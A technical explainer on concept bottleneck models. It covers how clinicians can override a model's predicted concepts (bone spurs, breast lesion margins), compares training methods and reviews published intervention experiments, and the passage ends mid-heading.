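# Overriding Concepts in Concept Bottleneck Models, and What It Offers Clinician Oversight

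## How a concept bottleneck model works and what it means to override a concept

A concept bottleneck model is a machine learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of *concepts*, which are findings or attributes that people can name and check, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray. It then computes its final prediction from those estimates alone. A user can override the model's estimate of a concept and see whether the recomputed prediction changes.

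Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and introduced them with the example of a radiologist using a model that grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis. She wants to know whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. A concept bottleneck model lets her find out because it contains a value labelled "bone spur" that she can look up and change. Developers train the usual kind of image model end to end, from pixels to grade, and it contains no such value, so she cannot test this.

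### The concept predictor and the label predictor

The first part of the model is the concept predictor, g. It takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and returns a list of k numbers, one for each concept: ĉ = g(x). The hat marks a predicted value and keeps it apart from the true value, c. The second part is the label predictor, f, which takes those k numbers and returns the final prediction ŷ. The whole model is therefore

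ŷ = f(g(x)).

The list in the middle is the bottleneck. In the knee model that Koh and colleagues built, each X-ray enters as 512 by 512 pixels, g reduces it to ten numbers, and f receives only the ten. Anything else in the image can affect the predicted grade only by way of those numbers. (The letters vary between papers. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, write h for the concept predictor and g for the label predictor.)

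Turning an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its assigned concept. Preparing the data takes more work, because every training example needs concept labels as well as a final label. Somebody has to mark the bone spurs and narrowed joints on thousands of X-rays, although the finished model doesn't need concept labels for new patients. Developers can train g and f separately or together, and this choice affects how well corrections work.

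The second step, f, can be an interpretable function such as a single linear layer, or it can be a black-box neural network, as *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for knees and a linear layer for birds. Anyone can read each concept's weight directly from a linear f, but with a network, a user who wants to know how much a bone spur matters for a particular knee has to change its value and see how the prediction changes.

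Two measures describe how well the model performs. *Task accuracy* is how often, or how closely, the final prediction matches the true label. *Concept accuracy* measures the same for the concepts, usually averaged over all of them. High task accuracy does not guarantee high concept accuracy, and overriding depends first on concept accuracy. If the number labelled "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, a radiologist who overrides it is changing something other than the model's estimate of bone spurs. Koh and colleagues write that they would not expect interventions on a model with low concept accuracy to give meaningful results. They also warn that a validation set can mislead, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation may still score well on images that share it.

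### Earlier models with the same structure

Two-step models of this kind existed before the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as hair colour, age and eyeglasses. A final classifier then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) worked with 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes that people associate with them. Their system could recognise a kind of animal from a description of its attributes, without any training pictures of it. Networks trained end to end soon became more accurate than these early models. According to Koh and colleagues, the impression that developers must give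 up accuracy to get nameable concepts dates from that period.

A retinal referral system weakened that impression. The system, presented in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018), uses a three-dimensional scan of the retina to recommend how urgently a patient needs referral. One network converts the scan into a map of 15 classes, covering anatomy, disease and image artefacts. A second network uses only that map to suggest one of four referral levels. The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients, the same error rate as a network trained to go straight from scan to referral.

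When the team switched to a different make of scanner, the first network mistook unfamiliar-looking structures for extra layers of the retina, and 46.6% of the referral suggestions were wrong. The team retrained the first network with scans from the new device and left the second unchanged, which reduced the error rate to 3.4% on 116 patients. The second network had been working properly on bad inputs. Correcting a concept relies on the same separation between the two stages, but a person does it by hand for one patient at a time. De Fauw and colleagues describe clinicians inspecting the tissue map, while Koh and colleagues focused on editing intermediate values, which they described as previously unexplored.

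### The knee and bird datasets

Much of the evidence on overriding concepts comes from two image datasets, and how their concept labels were produced limits what experiments on them can show.

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). NIAMS, the American institute for arthritis research, describes it in *Osteoarthritis Initiative* as a long-running observational study at several centres. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of osteoarthritis severity that radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. The concepts are ten ordinal variables (graded rather than yes-or-no): bone spurs at four sites in the joint, hardened bone (sclerosis) at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The team dropped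 eight other findings, including cysts, because they were too rare for the model to learn.

Some of these labels are less reliable than they look. Radiologists graded most of the findings only in participants who had at least grade 2 arthritis in either knee at any visit. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros, assuming the findings were absent. This left most grade 0 and grade 1 knees with identical concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the overall grade and joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. A single radiologist recorded the other findings, so the "true" value of a bone spur in this dataset is one person's reading.

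The bird photographs form the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Caltech lists 11,788 images of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image. *CUB 200 2011*, the dataset's technical report, sorts the attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour. A single crowdworker supplied each label, and workers differed on, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species.

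The vote removes noise, but it changes what a label means. Each crow is now labelled with the wing colour of crows in general, whatever its photograph shows. When an experimenter corrects the model with such a label, the model receives a fact about the species that a birdwatcher looking at one dark photograph might not be able to supply. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason, and because they assume that the person correcting the concepts makes no mistakes. The knee labels do not have this problem, since two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

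### Replacing a value and recomputing the prediction

An override, which most papers call an *intervention*, consists of two operations. The user replaces the predicted value of one concept, ĉⱼ, with another value. The model then runs f again on the edited list. If c′ stands for the edited list, the new prediction is

ŷ′ = f(c′).

The user can change several concepts at once in the same way. The concept predictor does not run again after an edit, so every concept the user leaves alone keeps its predicted value, even one that usually occurs with a concept she changed. The model does not learn from the edit either, so the next patient's X-ray passes through the same g and f.

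*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a photograph of a bird. The concept predictor misses the bird's striped chest, and the model predicts the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, f recomputes, and the model predicts the right species.

Instead of correcting a concept, an expert could ignore the model's answer and write down her own. Laguna and colleagues concede that a specialist could often do this, but they argue that the findings may be related to the diagnosis in a complicated way she does not know, so she can be sure of a finding and unsure what follows from it. Koh and colleagues make a similar point about birds, since most people can tell the colour of a wing but far fewer can name the species. The argument seems weaker for knee grading, because radiologists use these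 same findings to assign the grade, and one who notices that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur could probably regrade the knee unaided. Correcting concepts is most useful when the findings are easy to see but it is hard to work out what they mean together.

Other designs use concepts but don't allow a clean override. Some networks predict the concepts and the label side by side from the same image. Editing a concept has no effect on the label in these networks, because the label isn't computed from the concepts. Other models give f the raw image as well as the concepts. The image is then a *side channel*, through which information can reach the final prediction without passing through a named concept. Editing a concept has some effect, but the model may still detect the bone spur from the pixels. Researchers can also train a probe to read concepts out of a finished end-to-end model.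 The probe shows roughly what the model has detected, but not how to change one concept inside it without changing the others.

### Correcting a case and testing the model

People override concepts for two different reasons. A *correction* is meant to improve the prediction for the current case. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact. She changes the concept's value because she believes it is false and wants a more accurate grade for this patient.

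A *test override* is meant to show how the model behaves. The same radiologist might set the joint space to normal, even though she can see that it is narrow, to find out how much the predicted grade depends on it. If the grade drops from severe to mild, she learns that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the narrowing. Bogani and colleagues describe using overrides both to catch wrongly detected concepts and to check how robust a prediction is when the concepts change.

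A correction and a test override can look identical on the screen, but they call for different standards. A correction depends on the user entering a true value. Laguna and colleagues note that this value may be the ground truth or only what the user believes. In a clinic, belief is normally all that is available. A test override can use a value that everyone knows is false. Its result shows how the model behaves, so the resulting prediction does not belong in the patient's record.

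Many published experiments involve no users. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, no radiologist made the corrections; a program copied the recorded concept labels into the model and measured the change in error. A *simulated correction* of this kind shows how the model responds to good answers, but not whether a working clinician would supply them. Koh and colleagues say that a firm claim about radiologists would need careful studies with people.

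### A change in the model is not a change in the patient

"Intervention" is also an older term in medicine and in the study of causes, where it means acting on the world, such as by giving a drug or removing a growth. An override only changes a number inside the model, and the new prediction shows how f responds to that change. If deleting a bone spur from the list lowers the predicted grade, this doesn't show that surgically removing the spur would help the knee.

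For the same reason, a concept can be worth correcting even if it plays no part in causing the disease, as long as it predicts the label. Koh and colleagues use swelling as their example. Suppose swelling is closely correlated with arthritis but does not cause it, so inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not make the knee any more arthritic. Swelling would still be good evidence of arthritis. A model that missed it would tend to grade the knee too low, and a doctor who entered the true value could bring the prediction closer to the truth. Many of the signs doctors use to detect a disease are effects of it rather than causes.

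### An invented model of a breast lesion

The following example and its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and have no clinical validity. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a breast lesion on an ultrasound scan is cancer, using three concepts: whether the lesion's margin, shape and echo pattern (how the tissue reflects sound) each look suspicious.

The concept predictor gives each concept as a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of zero means a probability of one half. A positive logit means that the finding is more likely suspicious than not, and a negative logit means the opposite. The label predictor is linear:

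score = −1.0 + 0.8 × margin + 0.5 × shape + 0.3 × echo.

For one particular lesion, the concept predictor returns logits of 1.5, −0.5 and 0.4.

| Concept | Predicted logit | As a probability | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.5 | 82% | 0.8 | +1.20 |
| Shape | −0.5 | 38% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Echo | 0.4 | 60% | 0.3 | +0.12 |

The three contributions add up to 1.07, and with the constant of −1.0 the score is 0.07. The score is a logit, so the predicted probability of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.07)), or about 52%. Most of the positive contribution comes from the margin. Suppose a radiologist looks at the scan and finds the margin smooth. She overrides the margin's logit with a value that stands for "not suspicious", and because the margin has a positive weight, the predicted probability of cancer falls.

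## Training a model so that corrections improve its predictions

In the breast example, the drop in the predicted probability of cancer depends on the margin's weight of 0.8. Developers fit such weights during training to the kind of concept values that f receives then. If f received only the concept predictor's estimates, a radiologist's true value is an unfamiliar input, and the recomputed prediction can be worse even though she is right about the margin.

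### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In the formulas below, the loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and L_Y does the same for the final prediction. Each sum runs over the training examples, where example i consists of an image xᵢ, its true concepts cᵢ and its true label yᵢ.

*Independent* training fits each part to true values, without reference to the other part:

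f minimises Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

g minimises Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ).

During training, f receives only recorded findings. When the model is in use, f receives estimates from g instead, and a correction replaces one of those estimates with the kind of value f was trained on.

*Sequential* training fits g in the same way, and then fits f to the estimates that g produces:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

This lets f compensate for regular errors in g, which helps as long as nobody removes the errors.

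*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)].

Here training can also shift g's concept values away from their labelled meanings if this improves the final prediction. The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalises such shifts. The result is an ordinary end-to-end network when λ is close to zero, and approaches the sequential model when λ is very large.

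If f has learned to compensate for g's errors, correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. Suppose each point of bone spur severity should add half a point to the arthritis grade, and g always returns half the true severity. A spur of severity 2 should add 1 to the grade, but g returns a severity of 1. An independent f has a weight of 0.5, so it adds 0.5 before the radiologist enters the true severity and the right amount, 1, afterward. A sequential f has learned a weight of 1.0 to make up for the low estimates, so it adds the right amount before the correction but 2 after it. Real errors are less regular, so f can compensate for them only in part.

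### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues first measured each model's error without corrections. For knees, they used the root mean square error, which is in units of the merged grade (0 to 3) and gives large errors extra weight. For birds, they used the share of photographs whose species the model got wrong.

| Training method | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
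| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End to end, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the independent model's disadvantage of 0.017 is smaller than its variation between training runs (0.024, or two standard deviations). Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy there. It did reduce accuracy on the bird task, but joint training recovered most of the loss.

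A program then corrected the knee concepts one at a time, in an order chosen beforehand using validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Once the program had corrected all ten, the independent model had a lower error than the other two models. Since most of the corrected values were one radiologist's readings, Koh and colleagues took these results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone.

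Correcting concepts slightly increased the error of a joint knee model that the team trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. This model's concept values also matched the true ones less closely. Yet the team selected the same weight, 0.01, for its main bird model, which predicted its concepts accurately, so a builder can't assume that a value of λ that is safe in one project will be safe in another.

The team also replaced the small network that served as f in the knee model with a single linear layer. Corrections then helped less, although task and concept accuracy before correction were about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. A linear layer adds a fixed amount for each finding whatever the other findings are, so it may make poorer use of exact values. The result shows that two models with similar accuracy can respond differently to the same corrections. Models with linear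 label predictors can still benefit from corrections, since the bird models had them and most improved.

For birds, the program corrected related attributes together, so one correction covered every possible wing colour. It skipped parts of the bird not visible in the photograph. It chose the groups at random, and the error fell substantially only after several corrections. The independent model again improved the most, while the joint model did not improve.

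Koh and colleagues suspected that the scale of the concept values was part of the cause. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives logits, and a plain "yes" has no natural logit, so the team had to choose a value to represent it. They trained another joint model in which f received probabilities. Corrections worked better in this model, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

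In later experiments, Laguna and colleagues report that the choice of training method made little difference to a concept bottleneck model on their synthetic data. But when they used sequential training to build such models on top of already trained networks, corrections reduced performance on synthetic data whose concepts left out part of what determined the label. On chest X-rays, corrections to these models ranged from slightly helpful to harmful. The training method may matter little when the concepts cover everything relevant and more when they do not, but these results are weak evidence for that.

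### Giving each concept a vector

An incomplete list of concepts is a problem even before anyone makes a correction. If f receives one number per concept and the list omits something important, either task accuracy or the faithfulness of the concepts suffers. Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck is one remedy, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept Embedding Models* that this makes corrections much less effective. They represent each concept by a vector (an embedding) instead of a single number.

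For each concept j, their network computes two vectors from the image. One, vⱼ⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, vⱼ⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring function takes both vectors and estimates the probability pⱼ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives a mixture of the two:

vⱼ = pⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) vⱼ⁻.

To correct the concept, the user sets pⱼ to 1 or 0. If the model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.1 but the radiologist can see one, she sets pⱼ to 1, which replaces a mixture that was nine-tenths the "absent" vector with the "present" vector alone. With k concepts and vectors of length m, f receives k × m numbers instead of k.

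The extra numbers can hold information that the concept labels miss, but they also make the model harder to inspect, because the user sees the probability while f uses the vector. Both vectors come from the image, so even after a correction f receives details of the image that no one has named. These details can allow leakage (information about the label beyond what the concepts mean).

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on the bird photographs and on celebrity faces, where the model used six concepts to help separate 256 classes. They report that simulated corrections improved its accuracy more than that of standard concept bottleneck models.

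### Rehearsing corrections during training

When a clinician corrects two of ten findings, f receives two true values and eight estimates. None of Koh's three methods trains f on such a mixture, because independent training uses only true values and the other two use only estimates.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues dealt with this by correcting concepts at random while training their embedding models. Each concept's predicted probability has a fixed chance of being replaced with the true value. When this happens, training on the final prediction's error adjusts only the vector that matches the true value, so the "present" vector is trained on cases in which the finding is present.

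A follow-up paper, *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023), identified two weaknesses in random rehearsal. First, it penalises a wrong final prediction equally whether f has received one true value or many, so training does not push the model to improve as it receives more corrections. Second, it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, although a sensible user would mostly correct the informative ones.

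Their revised training works in four steps:

1. The program fills in the true values of a randomly chosen set of concepts, and the model predicts the label.
2. The program draws a number T, which is how many further concepts to correct.
3. A small network, trained alongside the model, picks those concepts one at a time, and the program fills in their true values.
4. The model predicts the label again.

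The loss for the final prediction combines the error before these T corrections, L_before, with the error after them, L_after:

L = (L_before + γᵀ L_after) / (1 + γᵀ).

The developer sets γ to 1 or more. With γ = 1.1 and five corrections, γᵀ is about 1.61, so the later error counts for about 62% of the loss. After ten corrections it counts for about 72%. The loss penalizes a mistake more when the model has received more corrections. Two other terms keep the concept predictions accurate and train the small network to pick useful concepts.

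Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the resulting model clearly outperformed the alternatives when it received corrections and remained competitive without them. However, training used only accurate corrections. Teaching f to respond strongly to these may also make it more sensitive to wrong ones, which matters if clinicians disagree about a finding.

### Correcting a network that has no concept layer

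A hospital may already have an accurate end-to-end network that it doesn't want to replace. Laguna and colleagues propose a way to change the concepts that a probe reads out of such a network. Their method needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

They pick a layer inside the network. Call the part before it h and the part after it f, so that an image x produces the activations z = h(x) and the prediction ŷ = f(z). They first train a probe, q, to estimate the concepts from z. When a user supplies an edited list of concepts c′, an optimiser searches for new activations z′ that agree with the list and stay close to the original ones:

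z′ = the value of z̃ that minimises w · L_C(q(z̃), c′) + d(z, z̃).

The first term measures how far the probe's output for z̃ is from the user's list. The second, d, is the distance from the original activations, and the weight w sets the balance between the two. The network then computes its new prediction, ŷ′ = f(z′). This is less direct than overwriting a number in a bottleneck. If the probe detects bone spurs inaccurately, the optimiser will find activations that make the probe's output match the user's list without representing a bone spur correctly.

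To compare models, Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability*, the average reduction in prediction loss that corrections bring about. For a concept bottleneck model it is

E[ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ],

where E is an average over patients and over the edited lists c′ that a chosen correction strategy, π, produces. For an end-to-end network, z takes the place of ĉ and z′ takes the place of c′. If the average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.45, intervenability is 0.15. Zero means that corrections make no difference on average, and a negative value means that they do harm. The result depends on π, so two models are comparable only if they receive the same kind and number of corrections.

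Since intervenability is differentiable, developers can also train for it. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the network to minimise

(1 − β) L_Y(f(z), y) + β L_Y(f(z′), y),

where β sets how much the prediction after correction counts. In their main experiments they set β to 1 and adjusted only f, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged.

On synthetic data whose concepts fully determined the label, corrections helped an ordinary concept bottleneck model much more than an untuned network. After fine-tuning, the network benefited almost as much, and corrections still had a clear effect with only 0.5% of the original validation set. When the concepts were incomplete, the end-to-end networks did better than the concept bottleneck model.

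The clinical test used two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. Corrections improved the networks' predictions only after fine-tuning, and then by more than they improved those of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. Fine-tuning did not worsen predictions made without corrections. On MIMIC-CXR, their AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) was 0.789 before fine-tuning and 0.808 after, compared with 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model.

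The task probably makes these corrections look more powerful than they would be in most clinical work. The networks predicted whether an X-ray had any finding, and the concepts were the other 13 labels, most of them individual findings, so knowing all the concepts nearly answers the question. A diagnosis that depends on the findings in a less obvious way would be a harder test.

### Several images and few concept labels

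Clinical data raise a problem that bird photographs do not, because one patient often has several images and a finding may be visible in only one of them. Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) used such data, ultrasound images of children with suspected appendicitis, in a concept bottleneck model. Such a model needs to combine a child's images before it estimates the concepts, so that a clinician can correct each finding once per child instead of once per image. Laguna and colleagues avoided the issue by keeping one X-ray per patient.

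Comparing scans taken at different times adds a complication, because some concepts are calculated from others. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares two brain MRI scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and classifies the response to treatment. The dataset contained 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. The model estimates tumour measurements on both scans, then uses fixed rules to calculate the percentage change and check whether it crosses a clinical threshold. If a clinician corrects the tumour's volume on the second scan, the rules update everything that depends on it.

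Tarek and colleagues also simulate corrections during training. They randomly replace each measurement with its true value, with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and penalise the model when its predictions with and without the replacements disagree. This incentive differs from a heavier penalty for errors after correction. It should keep f's predictions stable when true values replace measurements, but on its own it would also reward a model whose predictions did not depend on those values.

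Tarek and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the four response classes. Without corrections, the model scored 0.477. When a program corrected between one and eight concepts, starting with the most useful, the average was 0.576. The program ranked the concepts by their measured benefit in the same part of the data used to measure performance, so an order fixed in advance would probably do less well. When the program corrected concepts at random, the average was 0.392, and the score fell below the uncorrected model's after more than two corrections. Tarek and colleagues attribute the fall to partial corrections that left related measurements inconsistent. Removing the disagreement penalty also lowered the score sharply, but they tested this on one part of the data and without corrections, so the result does not show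 that the penalty makes corrections more useful.

Concept labels are also often scarce, since radiologists rarely have time to annotate every finding in thousands of scans. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained cancer models with individual concept labels for only 10% of patients in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*. For the rest, they used statistics on how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant cases. A program then replaced every wrong concept estimate with the recorded label. This raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules.

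The large gain for nodules needs some caution. Radiologists scored both the concepts and the label, a rating of how malignant a nodule looked, so the two may agree more closely than findings and a biopsy would. The program also had information about which estimates were wrong, which a clinician would have to work out. Ma and Gilhuijs calculated their statistics from the training patients' concept labels, so a hospital that had annotated only a tenth of its scans would need to get the statistics from elsewhere. They did not run the same corrections on a standard model, so their result doesn't show whether the extra statistics made corrections more effective.

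Some recent papers on clinical models don't report whether corrections improve predictions. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) reports accuracy, calibration and the quality of explanations, but no experiment with corrections. Given the results for Koh's linear knee model, good accuracy is not enough to infer that corrections would help.

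### Which method to choose

For a new model with a fairly complete list of concepts, the choice of training method depends largely on how many predictions clinicians will correct. Independent training suits a system in which they routinely check the findings, because it gave the best results after correction on both knees and birds, and f accepts true values directly. Without corrections, it was negligibly less accurate than joint training on knees but about four percentage points less accurate on birds. If most predictions will go uncorrected, joint training may therefore be preferable, provided the developer tries several values of λ and rejects any at which true corrections fail to reduce the error. Sequential training has the least support in these experiments, since it was no more accurate than joint training before correction and responded less well to correction than independent training.

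Concept embeddings make more sense when the list of findings is known to be incomplete and a longer list is impractical, but clinicians then cannot read everything f receives. Rehearsal can be combined with other design choices, and the best reason to use it is that clinicians will usually correct only a few findings. It makes training more complicated and adds settings to tune.

A team that already has a good end-to-end network can keep it and edit its activations, which requires far fewer concept labels than training a new model. The chest X-ray results suggest that it will probably need to fine-tune the network first. Concept labels add work for a team starting from nothing, but a smaller set of fully annotated scans may be enough. On knee X-rays, Koh's sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network.

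Published results can narrow these options, but the ranking may change with the data. Before choosing one, a builder can train two or three candidates and measure the intervenability of each on patients kept out of training. The simulated corrections should resemble the ones clinicians will make, probably a few findings per patient rather than all of them.

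## Choosing the value to write in, including zero

In the breast example, the radiologist finds that the lesion's margin is smooth. A number meaning "not suspicious" must now replace the model's estimate for the margin, a logit of 1.5. The developer has to choose that number in advance, and the choice can change the new prediction as much as the radiologist's answer does.

### One answer, several possible numbers

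"Set the concept to its true value" is a complete instruction only if f takes the kind of value a person would record, as it does in the knee model and the independent bird model of Koh and colleagues. In their sequential and joint bird models, f takes logits, so copying the recorded value doesn't work. A finding that is certainly absent has a probability of 0, and the logit of 0 is minus infinity. The developer has to choose a finite logit instead, and the user's answer doesn't determine which one.

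To mark a concept absent, Koh and colleagues wrote in the 5th percentile of the logits that g produced for that concept on the training data. To mark it present, they wrote in the 95th. This keeps the written value within the range that f received during training. They called the rule ad hoc, but it is still in use. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes the same percentiles of the predicted probabilities and converts them to logits, which gives practically the same numbers because a higher probability always has a higher logit.

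The program can instead write a near-certain probability, such as 0.01 or 0.99, or move the estimate just past the threshold of one half, to 0.49 or 0.51. It can also write the concept's mean over the training data, or zero. The table applies each convention to the smooth margin and leaves the shape and echo pattern unchanged. The mean and the percentile are invented, like the rest of the model.

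| Value written for the margin | Logit | Predicted probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 1.5 | 52% |
| Zero | 0 | 24% |
| Just past the threshold (probability 0.49) | −0.04 | 24% |
| Mean of the training logits | −0.8 | 15% |
| 5th percentile of the training logits | −2.0 | 6% |
| Near-certain (probability 0.01) | −4.60 | 0.8% |

The radiologist gave the same answer each time, but a hospital might send a patient for a biopsy at 24% and send her home at 0.8%. The spread is wide because each extra unit of logit changes the score of a linear f by the same amount, however close to certainty the value is. Going from a probability of 0.49 to 0.01 covers less than half of the probability scale but about 4.6 units of logit.

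The percentile rule can write the wrong value for rare findings. Suppose a finding occurs in 2% of the training scans and g detects it well. The top 2% of the logits then come from scans that show the finding, so the 95th percentile comes from a scan that doesn't. When a clinician reports the finding as present, the program writes a value that means "absent". The bird attributes narrowly avoid this problem because each occurs in at least ten of the 200 species, or 5%, but many clinical findings are rarer.

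A developer can also tune the written value. For each concept, they can try several logits for "present" and "absent" on patients kept out of training, and keep those that give the most accurate probabilities after correction.

### What a zero means

What zero means depends on how the model stores the concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero means the finding is absent, but on a graded scale, such as the severity of a bone spur, it means the lowest grade.

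On a logit scale, zero means a probability of one half. If the software writes a zero after the radiologist has seen a smooth margin, the input to f means that the margin is as likely to be smooth as not. The predicted probability of cancer still falls from 52% to 24%, but only because the zero removes the mistaken estimate of 1.5.

Copying a 1 into a logit model can do more harm. A logit of 1 is a probability of 73%. If the radiologist had agreed with the model that the margin was suspicious, and the software had recorded this as a 1, the margin's logit would have dropped from 1.5 to 1. The predicted probability of cancer would then have fallen from 52% to 42%, even though she had confirmed a sign of cancer.

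Some developers standardise their concept values by subtracting the mean over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero stands for the average patient. With the invented mean of −0.8, a standardised zero gives a cancer probability of 15%. An average value is not neutral evidence, because if most lesions in the training data had smooth margins, an average margin counts as evidence against cancer in f. The average also may not suit a hospital that sees different patients.

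In a concept embedding model, setting a concept's probability to 0 selects the vector for "absent", but setting the vector's entries to 0 gives f an input that represents neither presence nor absence. Such an input may never have occurred in training.

Zeroing a concept can be a useful test of how much a prediction depends on it, if the tester knows what zero means in that model. For corrections, it is safer to let clinicians choose between words such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious" and have the software convert their choice to the right value.

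### Small and large corrections on breast ultrasound

In a study of real breast scans, whether corrections helped at all depended on the value written in. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outlines lesions, estimates five findings for each one and uses them to predict whether the lesion is cancer. The findings come from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The team reduced each finding to two categories, benign-looking and suspicious. For example, a well-defined margin counts as benign-looking, and any other margin counts as suspicious.

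The data consist of 8,854 images from 994 women in a registry for Hawai'i and the Pacific Islands. Of these women, 249 had an invasive breast cancer diagnosed within a year of the scan. A radiologist with eight years of experience in breast ultrasound labelled the findings without knowing who had cancer, and these labels served as the true values. A second radiologist read 900 images, and the team measured agreement between the two on 620 lesions that both outlined. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

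| Finding | Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | Model's AUROC for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.730 | 0.916 |
| Echo pattern | 0.701 | 0.921 |
| Shape | 0.675 | 0.901 |
| Orientation | 0.568 | 0.842 |
| Posterior features (changes behind the lesion) | 0.309 | 0.616 |

The model did worst on posterior features. The radiologists also agreed least on this finding, so a "true" value for it is largely one reader's opinion.

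The team trained the parts of the model in sequence, so f learned from g's estimates instead of the radiologist's labels. For the simulated corrections, a program changed only the estimates that were on the wrong side of 0.5. A *minimal* correction set the right category's probability to 0.51, and a *maximal* correction set it to 0.99. Bunnell and colleagues tried both on three versions of f and measured how well each version separated cancers from benign lesions. One version had a side channel, a single number in the bottleneck with no label to constrain what it encoded.

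| Label predictor | AUROC without correction | Minimal correction | Maximal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

(In their abstract, Bunnell and colleagues report a rise from 0.876 to 0.885. In their detailed results, 0.876 is the score of a comparison model without concepts, under a stricter rule for matching lesions, and the linear model starts from 0.863.)

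Maximal corrections made every version worse, although they changed the values in the same direction as the minimal ones. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that f had learned from graded estimates, so values of 0.99 took it beyond its training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by training f on the radiologist's labels or by writing values between 0.51 and 0.99. A probability of 0.99 may also overstate how reliable one reader's label is, particularly for posterior features.

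The minimal corrections give f almost no information about which category is right, because a correction to "suspicious" writes a logit of 0.04 and a correction to "benign-looking" writes −0.04, which is nearly the same number. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from removing wrong estimates. Removing them would be useful in a clinic too, but the program used the labels to identify exactly which estimates were wrong, and a clinician would have to find them.

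With the side channel, minimal corrections brought no improvement. Bunnell and colleagues take this as a sign that f used the side channel instead of the findings. But f must have used the findings to some extent, because maximal corrections still reduced the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.851.

The differences are also uncertain. Only 50 women in the test set had cancer, and the linear model's 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.833 to 0.892 without correction, 0.857 to 0.912 with minimal correction). When an image had a single labelled lesion, the program applied that lesion's findings to every lesion the model had detected in the image, including any false detections. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks lesions, so a written value could improve the ranking and still produce misleading probabilities for individual patients.

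### Matching the written value to the training

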